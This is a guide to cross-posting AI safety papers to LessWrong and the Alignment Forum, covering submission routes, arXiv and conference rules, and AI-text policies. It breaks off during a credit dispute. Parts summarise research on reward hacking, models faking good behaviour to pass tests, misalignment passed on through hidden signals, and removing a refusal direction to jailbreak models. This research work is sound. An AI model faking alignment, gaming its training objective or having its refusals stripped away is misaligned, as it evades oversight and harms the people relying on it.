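# Cross-posting AI safety papers to the Alignment Forum and LessWrong

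## How a paper reaches LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

*Can Aha Moments be Fake?* is a paper about telling the steps that matter in a language model's written reasoning from the decorative ones. It is available as a preprint (a paper released before or without peer review) on arXiv, a moderated archive that does not peer-review submissions. Jiachen Zhao also published a ten-minute post version on the discussion site LessWrong on 23 February 2026. LessWrong's *MATS Program* page lists the post, with a link to the preprint in its header.

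Many AI safety researchers publish both a paper and a forum post about it. A cross-post is a version of a work on a second site, and in this field it is usually a summary of a paper. A linkpost is a forum post whose header links to the original, as Zhao's does. LessWrong is a public site on reasoning and AI where anyone may submit a post. The Alignment Forum is a vetted site for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act on people's values and intentions. Readers of both sites vote on posts and comments, and the votes add up to a score called karma.

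People shared papers on LessWrong before the Alignment Forum existed. LessWrong's *Academic Papers* tag, which covers posts that link to or summarise formal papers from elsewhere, goes back to 2009. People also share papers they didn't write. In May 2018, for example, Kaj Sotala linkposted a survey of the safety literature by Everitt, Lea and Hutter.

### Two sites on one database

Before 2018, technical discussion of alignment had its own small site, the Agent Foundations Forum. Arnold (2018), in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org beta*, explained that its design made it awkward to maintain and hard for newcomers to join, and that it served only one school of alignment research when researchers from different schools needed to talk to each other. The LessWrong team built a successor on LessWrong's code. The EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry dates the beta announcement to 10 July 2018 and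 the official launch to 29 October. Habryka (2018), in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, said a core goal was to make it easier for new people to start on technical work.

The founders of the AI Alignment Forum wrote in its launch FAQ that, two decades earlier, they might have put their effort into a journal or a conference. Those rely on peer review, in which chosen experts advise on whether to accept a paper. By 2018, the founders believed that a forum could do this faster and more thoroughly. The 2021 revision, the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, lists the advantages the team had in mind: immediate publication, easy sharing by link, and a "distributed rating of quality", which it glosses as "peer review", in quotation marks. The quotation marks are appropriate because votes come without a report and nobody has to vote.

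MacKinlay and Riedel are setting up a peer-reviewed journal for foundational alignment research, which they describe in *An alignment journal coming soon* (2026). They say preprint servers and forums avoid the slowness of existing venues, but "generally at the expense of quality certification and institutional legitimacy". They also say attention on these sites can follow trends and hype, so some work gets no proper scrutiny.

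The Alignment Forum and LessWrong share code, a database and user accounts. Everything on the Forum also appears on LessWrong, so an author cannot publish on the Forum alone. Most LessWrong content does not appear on the Forum. Karma is the main thing kept separate. Forum readers see only the karma that counts there, while LessWrong readers see a combined score with the Forum score beside it.

An administrator explained the reason for this arrangement in 2021, in the comments on *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*. Earlier alignment forums had mostly failed because too few people kept visiting them, and many of the researchers the team most wanted were already reading LessWrong. The team asked 34 early users whether the connection to LessWrong would make them contribute more or less, on a scale from 0 to 6 with 3 meaning no difference. The mean answer was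 3.7, and only one person answered below 3. They were hardly a neutral sample, though, because they had accepted an invitation to a site built by the LessWrong team.

### The routes onto the Forum

Alignment Forum members, who can post and comment there without review, have the shortest route. When a member publishes a post on the Forum, the software immediately puts it on LessWrong too. Members' comments on the Forum also appear on both sites. Anyone with an account can comment on the LessWrong copy, but those comments reach the Forum only if a member or an administrator promotes them.

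Non-members have had two ways to get a post onto the Alignment Forum since August 2021. One is to log in to the Forum with a LessWrong account and submit the post directly. According to Bloom's *AF Non Member Submission Success*, the submission then enters a review queue, and the author can expect a decision within three days. During the review, the post is public on LessWrong, where anyone can comment and the author can edit it. It stays there whatever the decision, and the team promises at least one sentence of explanation if it rejects the post. The administrators also watch how the post is received on LessWrong while they decide, and will probably accept it if several members are already discussing it there.

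The other way is to post on LessWrong and wait for a member or an administrator to promote the post, which makes it appear on the Forum too. Promotion has no deadline. Instead of waiting, the author can ask the team to consider a post that is already up, by email or through the chat button in the corner of the page. After promotion, the author keeps control of the text and can answer comments on the Forum directly, even without being a member. The author can also begin to earn the Forum's karma and vote with it.

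For a finished paper, submitting on the Forum is usually better. The post reaches LessWrong just as quickly, and the author gets an answer by a known date instead of hoping that a member reads it.

Every route passes through LessWrong, so its rules always apply. According to the team of the EA Forum, a separate discussion site, a new LessWrong rule requires authors to put AI-written text in labelled sections.

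### What the Forum takes, and how many people run it

As a rule of thumb, the team welcomes any thought worth raising with a colleague in the lab or at a research workshop. The first users had more specific preferences. During the open beta in 2018, the team asked the same 34 people to imagine one post a day and rate how often they would want each kind, from 1 (once a year) to 5 (a third of all posts).

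New theoretical alignment research scored highest, at 4.4. New machine-learning research of the kind that OpenAI's and DeepMind's safety teams produce scored 4.2, or slightly more than one post every week or two. Informal discussion of research methods and agendas scored 4.1. Explanations and summaries of alignment research that people had already discussed scored 3.7, and forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive scored 2.2.

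The 3.7 came from a question about repackaging old work, so it isn't a reason to avoid summarizing a new experimental paper. For a summary of a new result, the 4.2 is the relevant figure. These numbers may not describe readers in 2026, because the respondents were a few dozen invited specialists and the survey predates nearly all of the research on large language models that now fills both sites.

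The membership figure is also dated. The team said in 2018 that the AI Alignment Forum had 50 to 100 members and repeated that range in 2021, and it is still on the forum's About page. By 2021 several hundred researchers had contributed about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments, so most contributors cannot have been members.

### The dispute over membership

Outsiders could easily miss the difference between contributing to the Alignment Forum and being a member. In 2021 a doctoral student who worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, complained publicly about this in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*. The student had applied twice in 2020 and again by April 2021, and had never received a reply. The student got news only through a co-author, Owen Shen, who was a member and knew one of the moderators. The usual way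 to join was to post on LessWrong and perhaps be invited later. Shen published their joint review of interpretability research from his own account, and the student could not answer comments on it.

Besides the unanswered forms, the student objected that shutting people out loses the forum some good contributors and could harm AI safety's standing among other AI researchers, many of whom already thought its concerns were fringe. The suggestion to post on LessWrong instead did not help an academic who expected colleagues to see it as a rationality site with some political baggage.

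An administrator apologised and promised to fix the fault that had kept co-authors from replying. The administrator said that the team uses applications as information for its next round of invitations and does not normally answer them. Any member can promote anyone's post, which makes the role "more similar to being a curator, instead of an author", and most people with posts on the Forum were not members. The administrator added that researchers consulted before the launch had said almost unanimously that they would not take part in an open forum, because the comments on such sites were so poor.

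The student called the curator comparison "a huge shift in concepts" and asked the team to state it plainly on the site. The two still disagreed about access. The student thought that getting a safety paper into an AI conference had been easier than getting a post onto the Forum, and that a non-member on LessWrong could do little except wait and hope.

The student had the stronger argument about the process. In an older thread, *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, the person who had handled approvals recalled going through old applications before an event and accepting three or four people. People were expected to get in by writing comments good enough to be promoted, attending the right event, or doing alignment work that the approver already knew and liked. An outsider could not use these criteria to assess an application. The 2021 FAQ is more open about the standard, which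 is no easier to meet. Professional work on alignment is not enough, and an offer is likely only once several existing members are excited to see a person's work.

The administrator's answer matters more to someone with a paper to post, however, because an author does not need to be a curator. The review queue opened within months of the exchange. It lets authors request a place on the Forum and gives them a reason if they are turned down, which is much of what the student had asked for. The administrator had been wary of queues, partly because authors would get no votes or replies until somebody had reviewed their work. Publishing each submission on LessWrong immediately avoids that problem. The standard is still vague, since the administrators have said little more than that a post should be a good fit for the Forum.

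### Who cross-posts now

Fellowships produce many of the papers that arrive this way. MATS, a programme that pairs newer AI safety researchers with mentors, has its own LessWrong tag with several hundred posts. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs a four-month fellowship meant to produce a public output such as a paper, and reports that over 80% of fellows in earlier cohorts produced one. The company's researchers also publish on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, so a linkpost from Anthropic may lead there instead of to arXiv.

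The eight posts below carry the MATS tag and date from 2025 and 2026. Each links to work on another site or has the word "paper" in its title. The karma and comment counts are from LessWrong in late July 2026.

| Post | Date of post | Header link | Reading time | Karma | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* | 13 Jun 2025 | arXiv | 8 min | 239 | 43 |
| *Eliciting secret knowledge from language models* | 2 Oct 2025 | arXiv | 2 min | 69 | 3 |
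| *Petri: An open-source auditing tool* | 7 Oct 2025 | Anthropic's blog | 1 min | 77 | 0 |
| *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT* | 20 Nov 2025 | arXiv | 5 min | 92 | 3 |
| *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits* | 10 Feb 2026 | arXiv | 1 min | 16 | 0 |
| *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* | 11 Feb 2026 | none | 6 min | 26 | 0 |
| *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* | 12 Feb 2026 | none | 8 min | 63 | 8 |
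| *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* | 23 Feb 2026 | arXiv | 10 min | 24 | 0 |

The posts in the table all come from a single tag and are heavily weighted towards MATS. Only the Petri post, by Sam Marks, is connected to Anthropic. LessWrong lists the date of a post but not the paper's date, so the table doesn't give how long authors waited before posting. Nobody seems to have counted what share of MATS papers gets a forum post, and the figure for Anthropic's fellows is for papers, not posts.

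Four of the eight posts drew no comments. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, which is about making it harder to undo the removal of knowledge from a model, drew 43, three times as many as the other seven combined. Karma is also a poor guide to how much discussion a post gets. Petri had 77 points and no comments, and a May 2026 linkpost under the same tag, to interpretability work by the company Goodfire, had 164 points and two comments.

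## Whether a forum post is worth the work

If a paper is finished, a forum post about it is usually worth writing. The post should take two or three days at most, and often much less, and it shows the result to alignment researchers who might otherwise miss the paper or never open it. Turning a forum post into a paper takes much longer, and getting papers onto arXiv has become harder.

### Who reads what

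OpenAI opened a blog for its alignment research on 1 December 2025. In the LessWrong post *Announcing: OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog*, Bashkansky (2025) explained that much of the company's safety research was too short or informal for its main blog, and that "most OpenAI researchers aren't on LessWrong". *Hello World*, the new blog's introductory post, said OpenAI would publish sketches and notes early to get feedback, "by researchers, for researchers". So a forum post does not reach everyone who works on safety, even at the large labs, but it does reach people whom a company blog misses. One reader asked OpenAI to cross-post because they would be more likely to see the work on the forums, and Bashkansky agreed.

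Another commenter suggested that Google DeepMind should have a dedicated site too. A DeepMind researcher replied that the alignment team mostly posts its informal work directly to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and that a separate website does little for readers. The researcher thought its main value was that putting the company's name on a post improves the company's reputation. The name can also bring research more attention, but the researcher called this "a symmetric weapon" because it helps weak work as much as strong work, and considered it a drawback for informal research. The commenter then withdrew the suggestion.

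The argument is convincing for readers who already visit the forums, but weaker for OpenAI researchers, most of whom don't, by Bashkansky's account. An author whose company has a blog therefore has some reason to post in both places. DeepMind planned to do this for MONA, a paper on reward hacking (an AI system scoring well on its training objective without doing what its designers wanted), with one post for LessWrong and another for its blog on Medium, a general publishing site. In the same thread, the DeepMind researcher recalled that the LessWrong post was for people heavily involved in safety research and the Medium post was for machine-learning researchers with some interest in safety.

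The researcher described the usual readers of DeepMind's blog as people in the safety community who have little time and "aren't going to read a full paper". A summary on LessWrong can serve the same people, though nobody in the thread gave readership figures for either outlet.

arXiv reaches further outside the field. Jan Brauner made the case for it in August 2022 in a LessWrong post called *Your posts should be on arXiv*. Brauner was arguing for traffic in the opposite direction, from the forums to arXiv, and one commenter duly joked that arXiv posts should be on LessWrong. But the list of benefits also shows what a forum post alone would lack:

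- Google Scholar, the search engine for academic work, lists arXiv papers.
- Newsletters and recommendation tools that cover arXiv bring extra readers.
- A paper accumulates citations, which search results display. Citations attract readers, some of whom cite the paper in turn.
- Authors of machine-learning papers and Wikipedia articles can cite an arXiv paper with more credibility than a forum post.

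Brauner also thought that an arXiv paper stakes a firmer claim to an idea.

A former research consultant agreed with the point about search. When preparing evidence summaries for decision makers in industry and government, the consultant almost always left out anything that Google Scholar and the publication repositories did not index. Another commenter doubted that arXiv added much except status, since an ordinary search on an AI safety topic brings up LessWrong and the Alignment Forum first, and a web page is easier to search than a PDF. The two are describing different readers, since someone who types a question into Google may well find the forum post, while someone doing a literature review probably won't.

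Being on arXiv does not guarantee an academic audience either. David Manheim listed three papers that began on the forums. The oldest, on Goodhart's law (roughly, that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it), had 7 citations in its first year and 50 since. The other two had been up for about a year, and Google had not yet indexed any citations of them.

A paper is better shared as a full post than as a quick take, LessWrong's format for short informal notes, because quick takes are harder to find. According to Cam, in *Cam's Shortform*, search engines index them badly because the site's software marks links to individual comments as links not to follow.

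### Getting onto arXiv

Brauner wrote that submitting to arXiv takes less than an hour if everything goes well, and that preparing a forum post for arXiv can be as easy as making a PDF. David Holmes, who had 28 papers on arXiv, said in the comments that a submission usually took him under 15 minutes. However, Holmes was uploading finished academic papers and had never posted in the computer science section.

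Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum wrote a long forum post on grokking, in which a neural network first memorises its training data and only much later learns the general rule. Nanda printed the post to a PDF and uploaded it to arXiv, whose moderators rejected it as a "Blog post", a content type they do not accept. Nanda then paid someone about $200 to convert it to LaTeX, the typesetting system that most machine-learning researchers use. arXiv rejected that version too, without explanation, and Nanda gave up for the time being.

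The content was not the problem. One commenter had heard that Tom Dietterich, an arXiv moderator, thought well of it. Nanda and four co-authors developed the work into a proper paper, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, which reached arXiv in January 2023. ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted it that year.

Other authors had mixed results with arXiv. Steven Byrnes hired someone to turn a series of posts on brain-like AI into a PDF, which arXiv rejected without saying why. Byrnes suspected the layout, the casual tone or the interdisciplinary content, and put the PDF on OSF, another research repository. A commenter who had formatted a Word document to look like LaTeX had no trouble. Brauner's figure of an hour is a fair estimate of the upload time for somebody who already has a conventional paper, but it doesn't include the work of producing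 the paper.

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who also wanted the forums' best work on arXiv, suggested a much higher threshold than Brauner's examples might imply. As a rule of thumb, Hendrycks said, a blog post that took less than about 300 hours probably shouldn't go on arXiv. Hendrycks added that a researcher's first project usually isn't good enough, that papers should follow a standard conference format, and that conceptual pieces belong mainly in the Computers and Society section. arXiv itself has no 300-hour rule and has accepted papers that took less time.

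arXiv has tightened its rules several times since that discussion. In *Attention Authors* (2025), it announced that its computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. A position paper argues for a view instead of reporting new results. 404 Media reported that arXiv described this as stricter enforcement of existing rules, and that authors have to supply proof of the review. Research papers on the social effects of technology can still go up without it, according to The Decoder.

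The change matters a good deal for alignment because much of the field's influential writing is argument. Brauner's candidates for arXiv included Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* and Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. A moderator today could easily class a similar new work as a position paper. arXiv would then take it only after a peer-reviewed venue had accepted it, and until then a forum post might be the main public version.

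Since 21 January 2026, first-time arXiv posters have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their own field (Jones, 2026). People who have already posted in the same section are exempt. Brauner advised newcomers to use an academic email address, which was often enough to avoid needing an endorsement but no longer is. A fellow in a programme such as MATS can probably ask a mentor, but an independent researcher may have to write to a stranger.

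In May arXiv went further and announced one-year bans for people who submit AI-generated slop, according to Gault (2026). On 1 October it limited everyone to two new submissions per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the limit a stopgap. arXiv had received 40,363 submissions that September, up from 20,569 two years earlier, and they led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Dietterich, who now chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that good papers can wait days or weeks because a small share of authors submit so many poor ones.

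Most safety researchers do not finish two papers a month, so arXiv's limit of two submissions will seldom stop them. It applies only to the person who submits, as the blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out, so coauthors can take turns submitting. The risk is greater for someone who submits a blog post that arXiv may reject. Rejected submissions count towards the limit, according to Avasthi (2026), and arXiv warns authors whose work it has declined to expect closer scrutiny next time. They can appeal, but arXiv gives no feedback with its decision.

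arXiv's *Policies for specific content types* lists what arXiv usually refuses, including opinion pieces, proposals for future research, course projects, undergraduate research and "very short work". Blog posts are not on the list, despite the reason the moderators gave Nanda, but many good forum posts would fall under one of the listed categories.

### What the writing costs

The best figures on the cost of having both a post and a paper come from Issa Rice and Manheim. Rice first wrote a forum post about why people work on agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it means for a system to reason and choose well. Manheim pushed to make it a paper and guessed, in the comments on Brauner's post, that the rewriting had taken about 100 hours. Rice had kept a log:

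| Stage | Hours | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the forum post | under 20 | Rice's guess |
| Rice's work on the conversion | 89 | Rice's log |
| Manheim's work on the conversion | 20 to 60 | Manheim's guess |

Converting the post into a paper took between 109 and 149 hours, more than five times the 20 hours Rice spent writing the post. Manheim put the total closer to 150 hours, which surprised him. Rice's 20 hours exclude most of the reading and thinking, which happened during an earlier modelling project. The ratio still compares writing time, which is what an author choosing between formats needs to know.

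Manheim thought much of the extra time had gone into real improvements: more text, figures and citations. Some of it went into changing to a more scholarly style, struggling with LaTeX's margins and redrawing the diagrams in its graphics language, none of which added anything of substance.

Conversion time varies with how much the authors add. The Goodhart paper took Manheim, Scott Garrabrant and their helpers about a hundred more hours after the original post, partly because Manheim wanted to cover points of disagreement. A much larger project, a report compiled from a series of posts, had already taken at least a thousand hours but needed only a few dozen more, for paid editing. Its authors kept their screenshots and didn't use LaTeX.

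An author who starts with a finished paper has already done the most time-consuming part. The experiments and citations are complete, the figures can go into the post as images, and the author only has to shorten the text. The forums do not require LaTeX or a conference format. Rice's 20 hours were for writing a post after the thinking was complete, but without a paper to draw on, so 20 hours is a reasonable upper estimate for a careful summary.

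It remains an estimate, since nobody in the thread had timed how long it takes to turn a paper into a post. The time must vary widely. The Petri linkpost takes a minute to read, and an author could write a similar one from an abstract in under an hour, while Zhao's ten-minute read is a separate piece of writing. Good summaries are also harder to write than they look. In a discussion of a proposed alignment journal, one commenter said that running a newsletter of paper summaries well takes "very rare skills". Researchers summarizing their own paper have the advantage of already knowing what is in it.

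### Doing things twice

Even a quick post takes time that its author could spend on the next experiment, and it creates a second text to correct if the paper changes. Authors can reduce both the writing and the correcting by keeping the post short and leaving the details to the paper. Tools that draft summaries may save more writing time, though somebody still has to check the drafts. A few paragraphs and a link are enough for a result that interests only a handful of specialists who follow arXiv anyway.

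Readers can lose time too, if they read the summary and then the same material in the paper. Whether the post saves time overall depends on how many people read it instead of the paper. Suppose the paper takes an hour to read and the post takes ten minutes. A hundred readers will spend almost 17 hours on the post, so it saves time overall if at least 17 of them would have read the whole paper and no longer need to. This calculation leaves out the benefit to people who would never have opened the paper. The post has to be clear to help either group, and it should say at the top that it summarises a paper, so that people who know the paper can skip it.

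A commenter on the journal proposal wanted all relevant work linkposted to the forums, so that researchers would not have to follow arXiv tools, company blogs and personal sites separately. They opposed a new journal because they thought it would dilute attention.

That worry applies to discussion as well. OpenAI launched its blog with both a thread on X and the post on LessWrong, and readers of one can easily miss a criticism made in the other. But a paper that is only on arXiv has little discussion to divide, because arXiv has no ordinary comment section. It accepts formal "comments-on" papers, which it moderates, and allows each author only one per paper. A forum post gives readers of an arXiv-only paper a place to discuss it.

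An author who has also posted on a company blog or X can link from there to a single forum thread and ask people to comment in it. The LessWrong copy is the better choice because it shows comments from both LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

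## When to post and what to write

An author can post about a paper while the experiments are still running, on the day the preprint appears, or after a conference accepts it. The day of the preprint is usually best. The main machine-learning conferences allow public preprints during review, as long as the authors keep their names out of the submitted file.

### Before, with or after the paper

Posting an interim report lets researchers get comments while they can still fix a flaw or add a control. The risk is that the next experiment overturns the result after people have started repeating it. Nanda (2025), in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, describes a way to tell when a project is ready to write up that also works for interim posts. Researchers list what they have learned, show the list to someone else, and ask themselves how comfortable they would be defending the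 evidence. They can leave out anything they could not defend, or include it with a warning.

An interim post is a weak way to claim an idea first. NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, generally did not reject submissions for resembling papers posted online after 1 March 2026. Earlier papers counted as prior work, whether they were on arXiv or in a journal. The rule is about papers, and the senior reviewer handling a submission decides disputes over dates, so nobody can be sure that a forum post would count. An author worried about a rival team is better off posting the preprint.

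Waiting for acceptance keeps the authors' names from reviewers and lets the post describe the final text, but it delays the post by months. *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027* (Huang, Mairal and colleagues) lists a submission deadline of 22 January and a conference opening date of 31 July. Authors who wait may still face the embarrassment of a public rejection. ICLR reveals every paper's authors at the end of review, while NeurIPS gives authors two weeks to choose whether to make a rejected paper public.

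Publishing the post at the same time as the preprint avoids a delay and lets readers who want the details open the paper right away. arXiv can be slow to release a paper, so the author should have the post ready and publish it when the link works.

### What double-blind review allows

In double-blind review, authors and reviewers don't learn each other's names. A signed post about a paper under review could reveal its authors to a reviewer, but NeurIPS does not reject a paper because a version with names is on arXiv, another repository, a personal website or social media. It tells reviewers not to look for such versions, and a reviewer who comes across one can still review the paper.

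Authors submitting to NeurIPS should not write on the public version that the paper is under review there, and "aggressive advertising" during review may count as a violation. The preprint rule doesn't define that term, but its stated purpose is to let authors date their work and share it promptly while protecting the review. One factual post with replies to comments seems to fit that purpose. Promoting the paper repeatedly, or asking likely reviewers to share it, would be much harder to defend.

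ICLR had the same rule for 2026 and 2027: related arXiv papers by the same authors do not break anonymity, and any citation of them should be in the third person. The rule mentions only arXiv, so an author with a paper at ICLR should put up the preprint first and then a post that links to it. *A more open process*, ICLR's guide to its blog track, also calls reviewing papers that are already on arXiv "an overwhelmingly common practice".

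ICML 2026 also let authors post non-anonymous versions on preprint servers, according to BestHub's *What New AI Policies Are Shaping ICML 2026 Submissions?*. The organisers have since announced new review policies for 2027, so anyone aiming for the January deadline should read the 2027 call for papers before posting.

All three conferences are stricter about the submission itself. ICLR rejects without review any paper that reveals its authors in the main text or the supplement. ICML told authors to leave out acknowledgements, grant numbers and links to public code. NeurIPS bars links in authors' replies to reviewers, except to anonymous code that a reviewer has asked for, so authors cannot link to a forum thread there. Authors can thank a mentor or fellowship in the post, but not in the submission.

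### Abstract, summary or full copy

The quickest post is the paper's abstract with a link. Raymond Arnold, who announced the Alignment Forum's beta in 2018, has argued against posting academic abstracts to LessWrong unchanged. As an example, Arnold took the 179-word, one-paragraph abstract that opened a review of a research agenda and cut it to 113 words in three paragraphs, then to 69 words in one. Arnold thought the ideal was one long sentence or three short ones, followed by a few paragraphs of introduction. One of the review's authors agreed and replaced the abstract with a 62-word version.

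Another commenter suggested that abstracts are hard to read because they pack the paper's new terms into a few sentences when the reader has the least context, and that authors don't notice because they already know the terms.

A reader who skims many abstracts a day disagreed, saying that papers are for specialists, who find the abstracts perfectly readable. When Arnold added paragraph breaks to a physics abstract, the reader saw no difference except that it took up more space. Arnold was 70% confident that even this reader would do better on a comprehension test with the breaks, and 97% confident that most college-educated people would, but neither cited an actual test. A third commenter considered about 170 words a decent length and blamed bad writing rather than length.

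The objection is reasonable for an arXiv listing, where most readers are specialists. LessWrong has a more mixed audience, so an author who only has time to paste the abstract should at least split it into paragraphs, which takes almost no effort.

Posting the full paper lets people search the text and quote from it in the comments, but the post takes as long to read as the paper. A full copy makes most sense for a short paper, or for a position paper that arXiv won't yet accept.

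The limited evidence here gives no reason to pad a summary, though some authors may do so because they believe LessWrong rewards length. One commenter complained that a post there can hardly get a high score without being long, even when a paragraph or two would cover the point. The author they were replying to had seen the opposite. Two of that author's posts took about a month of full-time work and got 71 and 36 karma, while three that took a few hours each got 57, 60 and 121. The eight MATS posts listed earlier are too few to settle the question, but they don't support the complaint either: the median karma was 63 for posts that take at least five minutes to read and 69 for the shorter ones.

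A rewritten summary is therefore the best form for most papers, and much of Nanda's advice on writing papers applies to it. Nanda recommends building a paper around one to three specific claims, because readers rarely remember more than a few sentences. Nanda also recommends dividing time about equally among the abstract, the introduction, the figures, and everything else combined, because many more people read the early parts, which make up almost all of a forum summary.

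Nanda's advice on honesty also applies to the post. Authors should define their terms, discuss limitations, and distinguish "we found one example" from "this generally happens". The post can leave replication details and most of the comparison with earlier literature to the paper, but it needs at least one strong experiment so that readers have evidence to judge.

### The subliminal learning post

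*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) gives a good example of a rewritten summary. The team prompted a "teacher" language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers. The student came to prefer owls too, and misaligned behaviour spread in the same way.

The paper is dated 20 July 2025, according to Language Log's *Like learning physics by watching Einstein do yoga*, and the summary went up on Anthropic's blog on 22 July. Someone had already linked to the LessWrong version in a comment that day. The main text runs to about 980 words, or 1,250 with the figure captions:

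| Part | Approximate words | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Opening summary | 71 | The finding, the owl example, the danger and one limit |
| Introduction | 170 | How developers train models on other models' output, and the owl experiment |
| Experiment design | 80 | The steps from teacher to student |
| Results | 70 | The range of traits, data and models |
| Explanation | 150 | Searches for hidden clues, and tests across different base models |
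| Beyond language models | 135 | A theorem and an experiment with handwritten digits |
| Implications for AI safety | 108 | What could go wrong at a company |
| Closing bullets | 105 | The main findings again |

The post's opening is more concrete than the paper's abstract because it describes a teacher and a student that both like owls, rather than a student learning "some trait T" from its teacher. It also includes the most important limit, that the effect occurs only when teacher and student share a base model.

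The first figure diagrams the owl experiment, and its caption alone explains the whole result. Willison (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave it a personal prize for the best illustrative figure of the year so far. Later captions cover the controls and the number of training runs, which keeps those details out of the main text.

Links to the paper, code, Twitter thread and website come right after the opening summary. Two short sentences below them credit the fellowship and say that the article is also on Anthropic's blog. The blog version lists the authors' affiliations, while the Alignment Forum copy has only their names.

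According to the safety section, a company might train a new model on the written reasoning of a model that cheats on its training objective, and the new model might learn to cheat too, even though the reasoning looks harmless. The section describes models that fake good behaviour as a particular worry, because tests of behaviour may miss the problem. Forum readers are likely to care most about this section, which takes up only about a tenth of the text.

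The post's main weakness is that it says too little about the limits of the results. In the comments, Cloud and colleagues said they had failed to transmit wealth-seeking behaviour. They also explained that the theorem does not cover filtered data, although the main experiments filter the teacher's output. Both points could have replaced the closing bullets, which mostly repeat the opening.

The peer-reviewed version has a new title, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. When a title changes, the author should add the new one to the post so that people who search for either title can find both versions.

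### Text written with AI

LessWrong's rules on AI-written text have changed since 2025. LessWrong originally asked authors who wrote with AI to spend at least a minute on every 50 words, vouch for the result, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. The minimum time for a post as long as the one on subliminal learning was about 20 minutes. The team later said that the style requirement had amounted to a ban, which moderators enforced mostly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on everyone else.

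Since March 2026, LessWrong has required authors to put AI output in a block labelled with the model's name, or in a collapsible section. AI output includes text that an AI drafted and a person edited, and text that a person drafted and an AI substantially edited. Code is exempt, and so is text that a person wrote after using AI for research. A detector automatically rejects posts that score too high for unlabelled AI text, now including posts by established users.

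Light AI editing needs no label. A moderator explained in the comments that changes to scattered sentences are light, while rewriting several sentences in a row or adding paragraphs is heavy. Nanda objected that readers would take a labelled block for slop. Nanda often dictates a rough draft, has Google's Gemini tidy it, then edits the result. The moderators were happy with this, and the four example posts Nanda gave all scored zero on the detector. Authors who are unsure can ask the team before they publish. They can also ask an AI to suggest changes, then make those changes themselves by hand.

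LessWrong holds new users to a stricter standard on AI text. A note added to its 2025 policy bars first-time writers from using any. In the 2026 announcement, LessWrong says only that it is unlikely to approve a new user's post made up largely of AI blocks. A fellow who opens an account to share a first paper should write the whole post themselves.

Conference rules on AI use differ from LessWrong's, so an abstract that an AI has heavily polished can be acceptable at a conference and still need a label when pasted into a LessWrong post. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires a section in the paper that discloses AI use, while NeurIPS doesn't ask authors to document help with editing. The EA Forum has labelled posts automatically since July 2026, based on a detector's score.

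In *Let’s Get to the Point*, Radensky, Weld and colleagues (2024) tested AI help with paper summaries. They watched six PhD students use an early tool and then built a better one, Papers-to-Posts, which turns a paper into a bullet-point outline. The author picks which points to include, a language model drafts each section, and the author revises the draft with the help of preset commands, such as one for simpler terms.

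The team compared Papers-to-Posts with a tool that supplied a complete AI draft and let authors type any instructions. In the lab, 20 researchers each wrote about two of their own papers, one with each tool. They were significantly more satisfied with the posts they wrote in Papers-to-Posts, and they changed the draft more when using it. The two tools took about the same time, with no significant difference in mental effort. In a second study, 26 people wrote 37 posts without supervision. Those using Papers-to-Posts again changed the draft more for the same number of writing actions.

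These results cover the writers' experience, not whether readers understood the papers better, and more changes to a draft don't necessarily make it good. On LessWrong today, the tool's drafts would need a label even after careful editing. The planning step is still useful. An AI can outline the paper, and the author can choose the points and write the sentences.

### A short checklist

The written rules:

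- Read the preprint rule in the current call for papers.
- Keep names, acknowledgements and identifying links out of the submission.
- Don't write "under review at NeurIPS" on the preprint or the post.
- Label AI-drafted and heavily AI-edited text on LessWrong, and use none in a first post.

Custom and good judgement:

- Publish the post when the arXiv link works.
- Open with about 70 words that include a concrete example and the main limit.
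- Make one to three claims, and show the strongest experiment in a figure with a full caption.
- Explain why the result matters for safety, and mention what failed.
- Put the links to the paper and code near the top.

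## What forum feedback is worth beside peer review

Comments on a forum post can provide some of what peer review does, sometimes within a day. But they depend on the right person reading the post and replying, and many posts get no comments.

### A dispute over credit

On 27 April 2024, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues posted *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* as a preview of a MATS paper. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. The team found that this behaviour depends on a single "direction", a pattern in the model's internal activity that is stronger for harmful requests than for harmless ones. Models answered harmful requests when the team removed the pattern and refused harmless ones when the team added it.

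Dan Hendrycks, who had worked on an earlier paper about representation engineering (reading and controlling a model through its internal activity), objected in the comments. The Alignment Forum keeps much of the exchange in *All of Dan H's Comments + Replies*. The first objection was a message from Andy Zou, the earlier paper's first author, saying that its section 6.2 "shows exactly this". Zou also pointed to a notebook in the paper's code repository that jailbroke a model (got it to answer a request it should refuse) by adding a "harmlessness" direction.

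Arditi replied that the team had read section 6.2 before writing and that it reported a different result. Zou's directions distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones with 90% accuracy, even when extra text in the prompt had made the model comply, so the directions tracked whether a request was harmful, not whether the model would refuse it. Zou's team had then made one model refuse more often, whereas Arditi's team had made many models stop refusing. Arditi had not known about the notebook, which tried one prompt on one model. Arditi's team had tried a similar method and could not reliably stop refusals without making the answers incoherent.

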